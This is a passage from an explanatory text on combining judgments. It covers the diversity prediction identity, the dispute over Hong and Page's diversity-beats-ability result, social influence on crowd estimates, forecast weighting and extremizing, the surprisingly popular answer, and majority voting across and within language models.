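A short piece of algebra relates the error of an average to the errors of the individual guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

The variance here is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. To prove the identity, call the truth T, the mean guess c and one person's guess s. That person's error is

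s − T = (s − c) + (c − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(s − T)² = (s − c)² + (c − T)² + 2(s − c)(c − T)

Averaging over everybody removes the last term, because the distances s − c add up to zero. This leaves the average squared error on the left, and the variance plus the squared error of the mean on the right.

Suppose the guesses are 90, 110 and 130 and the true value is 100. The mean is 110, so its squared error is 100. The guesses have squared errors of 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. Their squared distances from the mean are 400, 0 and 400, which average 266.7. The difference between these two averages is 100, the squared error of the mean.

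Because a variance can't be negative, the average's squared error is never larger than the expected squared error of a guess picked at random from the group. This holds for guesses by people, instruments or language models, and unlike the jury theorem it needs no assumption about independence or competence. But the guarantee is modest, and in the example the average is no better than two of the three guesses.

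Scott Page, a social scientist who popularised the identity as the diversity prediction theorem, has presented diversity as being as important as accuracy. The political theorist Hélène Landemore went further, writing that one more unit of diversity reduces the group's error as much as one more unit of ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows why this is a mistake. Both quantities depend on the same guesses, so changing one generally changes the other. If the person who guessed 130 guesses 150 instead, the variance rises from 267 to 622, but the average squared error rises even more, from 367 to 900, so the squared error of the mean rises from 100 to 278.

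Among groups whose members are equally accurate, the one with more spread has the better average. If the true value is 100, two people who guess 110 and 110 are each off by 10, and so are two people who guess 90 and 110, but the second pair's average is exactly right. However, nobody can deliberately add spread while keeping individual errors the same unless they already know the answer, because they would have to move a guess to the opposite side of the truth by the right amount. A large variance also requires large individual errors, because the variance can never exceed the average squared error. Page made a similar point in a later book, where he wrote that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

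### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) make a stronger claim for diversity, though it concerns searching for a good solution rather than estimating a number. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they imagine an organisation that has tested 1,000 job applicants and could hire either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random. They give conditions under which the random 20 would do better.

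In their model, all solvers agree on the value of every possible solution. Each solver starts from some solution and moves to better ones until stuck. In a group, each member starts where the previous one got stuck, and this continues until nobody can improve the result. A small example from Romaniega has three solvers and four solutions, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Starting value | Solver A reaches | Solver B reaches | Solver C reaches |
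|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A is the best solver. But B and C together average 0.81, because C gets from 0.25 to 0.5 and B continues from there. A and C together average only 0.75, the same as A alone, because C can't do anything that A can't. Romaniega writes that no group without A can outperform A in this example, which is wrong by average value. A and B together always reach the best solution. A good team in this model has members who get stuck in different places, and it may or may not include the best individual solver.

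Hong and Page's main evidence is a simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver uses three different step lengths between 1 and 12 in a set order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. The solver (1, 4, 11) checks the point 1 step ahead, then 4, then 11, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads higher. Hong and Page ranked the solvers by the average value they reached from all starting points, then compared a group of the best ten with a group of ten chosen at random. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

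| Groups | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The solvers hardly differed in ability. In one typical run the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing members at random lowered the group's average ability only slightly.

They added a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, every solution except the best has some solver that will move away from it, and one solver is better on average than all the rest. If solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, then with probability one there are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ random solvers do better together than the best N₁ solvers from a separate draw of N.

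Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), uses a die to explain why the theorem proves very little. Let each face stand for one of six solvers, with solver 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six faces (the chance of missing one is about 1 in 1,500), and a group containing all six solvers always finds the best solution. Ten thousand throws will contain far more than fifty 1s, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of solver 1. In the model, fifty copies achieve exactly what one does, and any single solver is assumed to fail sometimes. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with one of its members, whereas an employer, who can't hire clones, would be comparing the 20 best applicants with 20 random ones.

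She also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. If two solutions tie for second place, a solver may move from one to the other, which satisfies the diversity assumption, without anyone ever reaching the best solution. Page replied that his book had required some solvers to find a better solution, not merely a different one. Romaniega answers that this wording isn't in the book. The economist Daniel Kuehn suggested a rule for breaking ties, but this only chooses between the two second-best solutions and never leads to the best. Requiring a strict improvement repairs the theorem, but it also makes the conclusion more obvious, because the assumption is then that somebody can improve on any solution short of the best.

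The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem and usually violates its assumptions. A solver on the second-highest point of the circle can improve only by landing on the highest, which is within reach about 1% of the time with steps of up to 20. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) defended the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* and repeated it on 1,000 random circles with groups of nine. The random group won 97.6% of the time, averaging 94.82 against 92.53 for the best nine.

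Why the random group wins is a separate dispute. Thompson attributed the result to randomness, which often improves algorithms, and tested groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. They did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But that measure compares lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random ones. On one of their circles, the best nine solvers used only five of the twelve step lengths, while nine random solvers can be expected to use about eleven, which gives them more ways out of a dead end. Diversity of step lengths therefore explains the result better than randomness does.

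Grim and colleagues are more critical of how people have used the result. On a random circle, the best solvers are merely lucky, since a list's success on one circle doesn't predict its success on another. Real expertise carries over to similar problems. To model it, they smoothed the circle by setting random values only every few points and joining them with straight lines. Lists that did well on one smoothed circle then did well on others too. These lists usually contained a step of 1, for climbing, and a step of 12, for jumping across valleys. Once the random values were more than about four points apart on average, the group of the best solvers beat the random group, though by a small margin (0.760 against 0.756 at an average spacing of six). Random groups did better again when solvers could choose from a wider range of steps, roughly three times the spacing or more. The best solvers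 also had the advantage when groups were small, but random solvers did better as groups grew.

Romaniega offers an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity. It assumes that the diverse group has one member who makes one solution worse, and that discussion ends whenever one member undoes another's change. The able group then always finds the best solution, while the diverse group sometimes doesn't. He claims only that modest changes in the assumptions reverse the conclusion, not that his theorem applies to society. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson defends a more modest reading, that Hong and Page's results refute the idea that the best team must by definition consist of the best individuals.

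All of this assumes that solvers can always recognise a better solution, so a bad suggestion does no harm. Estimators have no such check, and a bad estimate goes straight into the average. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) points out that the assumption is doubtful even in science, because researchers with the same evidence can disagree about which approach is better.

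### Seeing other people's estimates

If averages benefit from errors that differ, letting people see each other's answers might do harm. Suppose the guesses are again 90, 110 and 130, the true value is 100, and everybody moves halfway to the group's average. The new guesses are 100, 110 and 120. The individuals have improved, since their average squared error has dropped from 367 to 167. But the variance has dropped by the same amount, from 267 to 67, and the average is still 110. If everybody moves halfway again, the guesses are 105, 110 and 115, and the true value is outside their range. Anyone who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will be more confident in the average, although it is no more accurate than before.

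In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate facts such as crime figures. The students answered each question five times and were paid for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw their group's average, some saw everyone's estimates, and some saw nothing. Those who received information gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but their group's average did not become more accurate. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) shows that individuals can still become more accurate. People in groups of six judged a proportion three times, with a chance to revise after social interaction, and their median error on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8.

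An average can become more or less accurate when people don't all move the same fraction of the way towards it. If only the person who guessed 130 moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 90, 110 and 120, and the squared error of their average falls from 100 to 44. If that person stays put and the other two move halfway, the average rises to 113.3 and its squared error to 178. Influence therefore helps when inaccurate people revise more than accurate ones.

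The result also depends on who listens to whom. Suppose the other two see only the guess of 130 and move halfway towards it. The guesses become 110, 120 and 130, and the squared error of the average is 400. If they see only the guess of 90 instead, the guesses become 90, 100 and 110, and the average is exactly right. The group's accuracy then depends on one person, much as it does when voters follow an opinion leader.

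Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested both effects in 2017, in an online experiment with more than 1,300 people. Participants gave an estimate and revised it twice. In decentralized networks, everyone saw the answers of the same number of other people. In centralized networks, everyone saw the answers of one central person. A control group saw no one else's answers. The average became more accurate in the decentralized networks even as the answers became more similar, because people who started closer to the truth revised less. In the centralized networks, the result depended on the central person, and the average was more likely to get worse.

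The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Lorenz's students who saw everyone's estimates were also in a decentralized group, so network shape can't be the whole explanation. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that the effect of influence depends on how centralized it is and on how the estimates were distributed before people saw each other's.

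The distribution of numerical guesses matters because it is often lopsided. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) found that answers to most of 32 questions fit a lognormal distribution, in which most guesses are fairly low and a few are enormous. Those few pull the mean above the median. If the natural logarithms of the guesses have a standard deviation of 1, the mean is 65% higher than the median. When the median guess is right, the mean is therefore far too high, and following a typical individual would give a better estimate. When the median guess is half the true value, the mean is 82% of it, and following a typical individual would give a worse estimate. For the same reason, the median is the better way to combine guesses when people's typical guess is about right, and the mean is better when they tend to guess too low.

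*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes relying on people who resist changing their answers in response to others. This should work when those people tend to know more, as in Becker's experiment, but not when they are merely stubborn.

Groups that search for solutions can likewise agree too soon. Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, found in simulations that members who follow a randomly chosen better solution can outperform members who always follow the best one they know of. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that grouping people with similar knowledge works best in the long run, because it keeps the wider population diverse.

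### Whom to include

Suppose n judges err independently, each with expected squared error v, and k newcomers with expected squared error u could join them. The average of the original group has an expected squared error of v/n, and the enlarged group's is (nv + ku)/(n + k)². Comparing the two, the newcomers improve the average if

u < v × (2 + k/n)

Adding a second judge to a first improves the average unless the newcomer's squared error is more than three times the first judge's, which means a typical error 1.7 times as large. Adding a sixth judge to five equally accurate ones helps as long as the newcomer's squared error is less than 2.2 times that of each of the five. Adding considerably less accurate judges can therefore improve an average, but only up to a point. If five judges have a typical error of 10 and fifteen others have a typical error of 25, the average of the best five has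 an expected squared error of 20, and the average of all twenty has an expected squared error of 24.7. If the weaker fifteen had a typical error of 15 instead, the average of all twenty would be better than that of the best five, with an expected squared error of 9.7.

Shared errors limit the value of a large crowd, as they do in voting. If a fraction r of each judge's expected squared error is common to all, the average of N equally good judges has r + (1 − r)/N times the expected squared error of one judge, by the same formula that gives the effective number of votes. Five judges therefore achieve 80% of the improvement possible from averaging, and ten achieve 90%, whatever r is. After the first few judges, the quality of additional judges matters more than their number.

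Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick turned this into a rule in 2014, the select crowd. It ranks judges by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent questions, and averages the top five. They compared it with the average of all judges and with the single top-ranked judge, in simulations and on 90 existing sets of estimates and forecasts. Each of the simpler rules did well in some settings and badly in others, while the select crowd was accurate across a wide range. It works as a hedge because averaging five judges still cancels much of their error when the ranking is mostly luck, and leaves out the worst judges when the ranking reflects skill.

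### Equal or fitted weights

One can give weaker judges less weight instead of dropping them. For independent, unbiased forecasters, the best weights are inversely proportional to their expected squared errors, which is the numerical counterpart of the log-odds weight. John Bates and Clive Granger started the modern study of such combinations in 1969. Forecasters soon noticed that a simple average often does at least as well as weights fitted to past performance. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after combining many forecasts of economic growth in seven countries. Their most successful combinations, like the simple mean, reacted least to recent performance.

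Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they have to be estimated. Suppose two forecasters have typical errors of 10 and 12. Equal weights give an expected squared error of (100 + 144)/4 = 61, and the best weights, 0.59 and 0.41, reduce it only to 59. Weights fitted to ten past forecasts are often far from the best ones and give about 64 on average. Fitted weights would start to beat equal ones only after about thirty past forecasts, or more than seven years of quarterly figures. By then the forecasters may have changed their methods.

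Correlated errors make fitting weights riskier. If the past errors of these two have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for the best weights gives 1.29 to the better forecaster and −0.29 to the other, subtracting part of the weaker forecast to cancel the shared error. If the true correlation is 0.6, those weights give an expected squared error of 124, compared with 97 for the simple average and 100 for the better forecaster alone. In 2009, Smith and Wallis proposed estimation error as the explanation of the puzzle.

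Equal weights are a poor choice when it is well established that forecasters differ greatly in accuracy. If their typical errors are 10 and 30, the simple average has an expected squared error of 250, compared with 100 for the better forecaster alone and 90 for the best weighted average. Dropping the weaker forecaster therefore achieves most of the gain without anyone having to estimate a weight. When the forecasts are probabilities, whether to push the average towards 0 or 1 also depends on how much information the forecasters share.

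## Using confidence and predicted votes when the majority is wrong

A majority vote counts a guess as much as a confident answer. Some rules also ask voters for other information, such as how confident they are or how they expect others to vote. This information can sometimes show that the minority is right.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A voter's confidence is the probability they assign to their own answer. Competence is an average over many questions, but confidence can change from one question to the next. Suppose voters are independent and calibrated, meaning they are right on 80% of the questions where they claim 80% confidence. The best weight for a vote is then the log-odds weight, with confidence in place of competence. If two voters choose A with confidence 0.6, they multiply the odds for A by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A third who chooses B with confidence 0.9 multiplies the odds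 for B by 9. If the options were equally likely beforehand, B is now four times as likely as A, although A has the majority.

Most experiments use a simpler version that adds up the confidence ratings on each side, and its results are mixed. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, compared several rules on 290 questions with confidence ratings. Their figures imply that weighting by confidence led to about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, asked self-described experts to predict all 256 games of an American football season. The experts' more confident predictions were more often right, but weighting by confidence picked 166 winners, compared with 172.5 for the simple majority (a tie counts as half).

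Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help when confidence follows popularity. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because they know it as a large, historic city. The capital is Harrisburg. The misleading clue that makes the wrong answer popular also makes people sure of it, and Prelec and colleagues found that the yes and no voters were about equally confident. Even a more confident minority usually loses. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) imagine that 70% of people wrongly think Reno is east of Los Angeles, with an average confidence of 3.5 out of 5, and 30% correctly think it isn't, with an average of 4.5. Multiplying each group's share by its average confidence, the wrong answer wins by 2.45 to 1.35. For the right answer to win, the minority's average confidence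 would have to be above 8, which is impossible on a five-point scale.

### Why an average forecast is too cautious

Forecasters often state a probability instead of voting yes or no. Suppose two forecasters both start from even odds that a bill will pass, then each sees a different, independent piece of evidence and arrives at 0.7. Any weighted average of their forecasts is also 0.7, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers it combines. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so someone who had seen both would put the odds at 5.44 to 1, a probability of 0.845. Satopää and Ungar (2015) write that a weighted average does not behave as if it collects the forecasters' information.

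The usual correction is *extremizing*, which pushes the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. One common formula takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raises it to a power d. For the two forecasters, d = 1 leaves the forecast at 0.7 and d = 2 gives 0.845. The right value of d is N if N forecasters start from even odds and all have separate evidence, and 1 if they all have the same evidence.

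Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add that the limits of the probability scale distort averages. Suppose the right forecast is 0.95 and three people misjudge it by −0.1, 0 and +0.1. Forecasts can't go above 1, so theirs are 0.85, 0.95 and 1. The average is 0.933, while the median is still 0.95. Random errors near the ends of the scale therefore pull the average towards one half. Their other reason is that different forecasters know different things, as in the example of the bill.

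Extremizing has worked well on questions about world politics. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues also found that it improved average forecasts of international events. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) concludes from such results that if a combined forecast improves when it moves outside the range of the individual forecasts, the forecasters probably differ because they have different information, and not just because of random error.

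Shared evidence weakens the case for extremizing. Suppose both forecasters of the bill had read the same newspaper report, which multiplied the odds by 1.5, and the rest of their evidence was separate. Multiplying their odds together counts the report twice, so we divide the product by 1.5. The combined odds are then 5.44/1.5 = 3.63 to 1, a probability of 0.78, and the right value of d is about 1.5. Forecasters who can see each other's forecasts share even more evidence. If each of the two had learned of the other's 0.7 and updated correctly, both would say 0.845, and extremizing with d = 2 would produce an unjustified 0.97.

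The direction of the push also depends on where the forecasters started. If bills of this kind pass 20% of the time, and two forecasters each have separate evidence that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, their combined evidence raises it to 0.64. But pushing the average of 0.4 away from one half would lower it. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore recommends pushing away from the base rate, the frequency of such events. On several public datasets, its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

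Nobody knows exactly how much evidence forecasters share, so someone has to choose d, usually by fitting it to past questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an online forum post, objects that the freedom to choose d makes it easy to find a value that looks good in hindsight.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues ask voters for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. Their rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer. When they asked people whether Seattle is the capital of Washington, 68% said yes, but the average prediction was that 89% would. "No" therefore got 32% of the votes against a predicted 11%, so the rule chooses "no", which is correct because the capital is Olympia.

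They use a simplified model of the Philadelphia question to explain why this works. There are two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. In the first, 20 out of 21 people (95%) vote yes. In the second, a third of people have learned that the capital is elsewhere, so only 67% vote yes. Voters know these percentages, but not which world they live in. Before considering their own knowledge, they put the odds that Philadelphia is the capital at 7 to 5.

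1. Each voter updates on their own evidence. By Bayes' rule, yes voters are 67% confident in yes, and no voters are 83% confident in no.
2. Each voter predicts the vote by averaging over the two worlds. A yes voter expects 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67% = 86% to vote yes. A no voter gives the second world more weight and expects 71%.
3. Two thirds of the voters predict 86% and one third predict 71%, so the average prediction is 81%.
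4. The actual share is 67%. "Yes" falls short of its prediction, and "no" beats its own, with 33% against 19%.

The comparison question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, the voters' shared knowledge favours "no" by 2 to 1.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if yes is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if no is correct | 67% | 17% |
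| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong, even if every voter reasons perfectly. The predicted votes differ between the questions, and using them gives the correct answer to both.

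The result holds generally for questions with two options. People who vote for an option think it more likely than people who vote against it do, so a vote for an option is evidence in its favour and must be more common when the option is correct. Every voter's prediction lies between the vote share expected if the option is correct and the share expected if it is not, so on average voters underestimate the support for the correct answer. In a very large group of ideal voters, the surprisingly popular answer is always the one that best fits the available evidence. It can still be false if that evidence is misleading, as with the jurors who all saw the same security recording.

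Real people don't calculate like this, but the rule can still work if they take some shortcuts. For example, voters can predict the vote in the world they think more likely. Those who are right then predict accurately, and those who are wrong underestimate the vote for the correct answer. If everyone finds the second question too hard and predicts an even split, the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote.

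The rule does need a minority that knows the truth and expects to be outvoted, and a majority that expects most people to agree with it. Prelec told Scientific American that in most cases "the expert knows what the non-expert will think." But a mistaken minority may also know what the majority will think. Suppose 10 out of 100 people believe the Moon landings were faked and expect 20% of people to agree, while the other 90 expect only 5% to believe it. The average prediction is 6.5%, less than the actual 10%, so the conspiracy theory is surprisingly popular. This can't happen in the model, because voters there know how many people would believe the theory if it were false.

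### Results with human voters

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items for which they also measured confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though that difference could be chance.

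The rule cut errors most, by 48%, on questions about American state capitals. These questions suit it very well because each asked whether a state's most populous city was its capital, which is tempting to believe but usually false. On 80 trivia questions, the rule cut errors by only 14%. People answering those mostly predicted near-even splits, which gave the rule little chance to overturn the majority.

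In another test, 20 art professionals judged whether each of 90 artworks had a market price above $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging it to be above that threshold, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so a majority vote counted that shared knowledge twenty times. The surprisingly popular rule in effect needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive, which removed the bias.

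Later studies applied the rule to future events, where its advantage has been small. For their football study, Lee and colleagues recruited 100 people a week online and used only those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, an average of 18 a week. Rutchick and colleagues ran three studies, published their analysis rules in advance, and used a quiz to identify knowledgeable participants. For their basketball study, they recruited mainly from online forums for fans and gamblers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, alongside statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

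| Events and voters | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football 2017, self-described experts | 67.4 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Football 2018, all voters | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| Football 2018, best quiz scores | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| US elections 2018, all voters | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| US elections 2018, best quiz scores | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
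| Basketball 2019, knowledgeable fans | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The surprisingly popular rule came first among the three voting rules in every group of knowledgeable voters shown here, but its lead over the majority vote was only 1.5 to 6.5 events, too small to rule out luck in any one study. It also did worse than the majority vote among the 32 people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics (71.8% against 77.3%). In 2018 and 2019, FiveThirtyEight beat all three rules.

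A likely reason is that nobody knows who will win a football game. Questions about the future may lack the informed minority that exists for a question about a state capital. Lee and colleagues say the key question is whether, and how often, some people have real insight into a surprise winner.

Other researchers use the same kind of question to decide whose probability forecasts to trust. They ask each forecaster to predict the others' average forecast, and use the replies to identify experts when nobody has a track record (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020, *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*; Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022, *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*).

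### Inferring the predictions from agreement between language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so one can measure how often they agree instead of asking them to predict each other's answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, first released in October 2025 and revised in May 2026, develop two rules along these lines. (A later section describes an experiment in which asking models directly for confidence and predictions failed.)

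The first, Optimal Weight, uses the version of the log-odds weight that Dong and colleagues gave to websites. For a model of competence p and a question with K options, the weight is log((K − 1) × p/(1 − p)). On a question with four options, a model that is right 40% of the time has a weight of log(3 × 0.4/0.6) = 0.69. One that is right 25% of the time, the same as guessing, has a weight of zero. Ai and colleagues shuffle the options at random so no wrong label is more likely than another. As with two options, no rule does better if the models are independent. Ai and colleagues also prove that the weighted vote beats the best single model unless that model outweighs all the others combined. A version of the proof also covers questions of varying difficulty, which make models fail together.

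Without an answer key, the models' competences are unknown, so Ai and colleagues estimate them in two ways. The first finds the competences that best reproduce how often the models agree, much like the method for three voters described earlier. The second scores the models against provisional answers from Inverse Surprising Popularity, the paper's second rule.

That rule builds on the surprisingly popular rule. In place of a human voter's prediction, it uses how often one model in a pair gives a certain answer when the other does. The inverse version calculates what each model would have predicted had it given a different answer. With two options, the ordinary rule weights each model by its average rate of disagreement with the others, and the inverse rule weights it by its average rate of agreement.

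Agreement is the better guide for the same reason as in Feld's exam without an answer key. Suppose two models are always right and two guess. The accurate models always agree with each other and agree with the guessers half the time, for an average of 2/3, while each guesser's average is 1/2. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, which happens on a quarter of questions, the vote is tied. The inverse rule then picks the accurate pair's answer, by 1.33 to 1, and the ordinary rule picks the guessers' answer, by 1 to 0.67. Overall, the inverse rule is always right, the majority with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, and the ordinary rule is right 75% of the time. People's predictions work differently because people can know that a particular question is a trap, whereas a rate of agreement is an average over all questions.

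In a simulation with two options and four independent models of competence 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the inverse rule was right on 90.5% of questions, the majority on 85.1% and the ordinary rule on 79.9%. The known best weights gave 91.4%, and the best model alone 90.3%. All the rules accept a three-to-one vote, so they differ only on the 21% of questions where the models split two to two. The inverse rule's advantage over the majority shrank from 5.4 percentage points with two options to about 1 point with ten.

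The theorem about the inverse rule guarantees that the correct answer's average margin, meaning its votes minus its predicted votes, is at least as large under the inverse rule as under majority voting, and at least as large under majority voting as under the ordinary rule. A larger average margin doesn't have to mean more correct answers, so the theorem guarantees less than these figures may suggest. In one test on real data, the ordinary rule beat the majority in 15 of 16 groups of models.

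Those tests used three datasets: 56,380 pairs of chatbot responses, where the task was to pick the one people preferred; 109,820 four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark; and 11,785 predictions of whether a mother in an Indian health programme would listen to her next automated call. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4).

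| Rule | Preferred responses | Exam questions | Health calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Optimal Weight, estimated | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

The gains over the majority are small, between 0.5 and 1.5 points, but consistent. Across 16 groups of strong and weak models on all three datasets, both rules beat the majority in at least 95% of cases. On the exam questions, the best single model beat every way of combining the four models, but identifying it requires an answer key.

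The gains were larger when models differed more in quality, reaching 14 points on the health calls. There, the weighted vote scored exactly 84.3% in all four groups that included Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, whichever other models were in them. The vote probably matched Phi-4's answers, so the gain came from ignoring the weaker models.

Neither rule helps much when models make the same mistake. On the 13,886 exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the majority was right 17% of the time, the inverse rule 19% and the estimated best weights 25%. Adding a weaker model from the same family as each original, for a total of eight models, made every tested rule less accurate on all three datasets.

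## Voting over repeated answers from one language model

Ai and colleagues gave each of several models one vote. Another method is to ask a single model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, as with the chatbot and its word problem. Whether the vote helps depends on why the answers differ.

### Why the answers differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, a token with an ordinary probability of p gets a probability proportional to p^(1/T). If three tokens have ordinary probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes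 the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding.

One different word early on can lead to a different method and a different result. The probability of a final answer is the total probability of all the chains of reasoning that end in it (*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, 2025). The most likely chain doesn't always end in the most likely answer. Suppose the chatbot can start its word problem in three ways. The first has probability 0.4 and leads to 64, while the other two have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25 and both lead to 56. Greedy decoding always takes the first way and answers 64, although 60% of random runs would end in 56.

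### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They expected correct solutions to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differed, and mistaken ones to reach different answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from this vote and from a single greedy answer on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and on the harder part of ARC, which contains school science questions.

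| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | ARC, greedy | ARC, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 42.9 | 49.5 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 85.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 83.6 | 87.5 |

Voting removed 41% of PaLM's errors on GSM8K. It did not help when a model could not do the task at all. UL2, for example, had zero accuracy at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

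Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model gave it. This scored 74.1% with PaLM on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions about the same probability.

### Random slips and stable mistakes

A model's answers to a given question are independent because it generates each one afresh. Few juries can meet the condition of independence. But Condorcet's other condition, competence, has to hold for each question separately, and on some questions the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

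As the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the votes settles near the probability that the model gives it in a single run. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) uses the law of large numbers to show that the vote therefore approaches the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model knows the method but makes a random arithmetic slip in a third of its runs, the slips lead to different numbers and the correct answer wins the vote. If it has learned a wrong formula and uses it in most runs, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen than it would be in a single run.

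Suppose each run has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 45% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. The other 15% of runs give scattered answers that never repeat, and ties are broken at random.

| Runs | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vote is right | 40% | 45% | 39% | 29% | 4% |

A few runs help slightly, because the vote discards the scattered answers. With more runs, the wrong answer wins more and more often, because the model gives it five percentage points more often than the right one.

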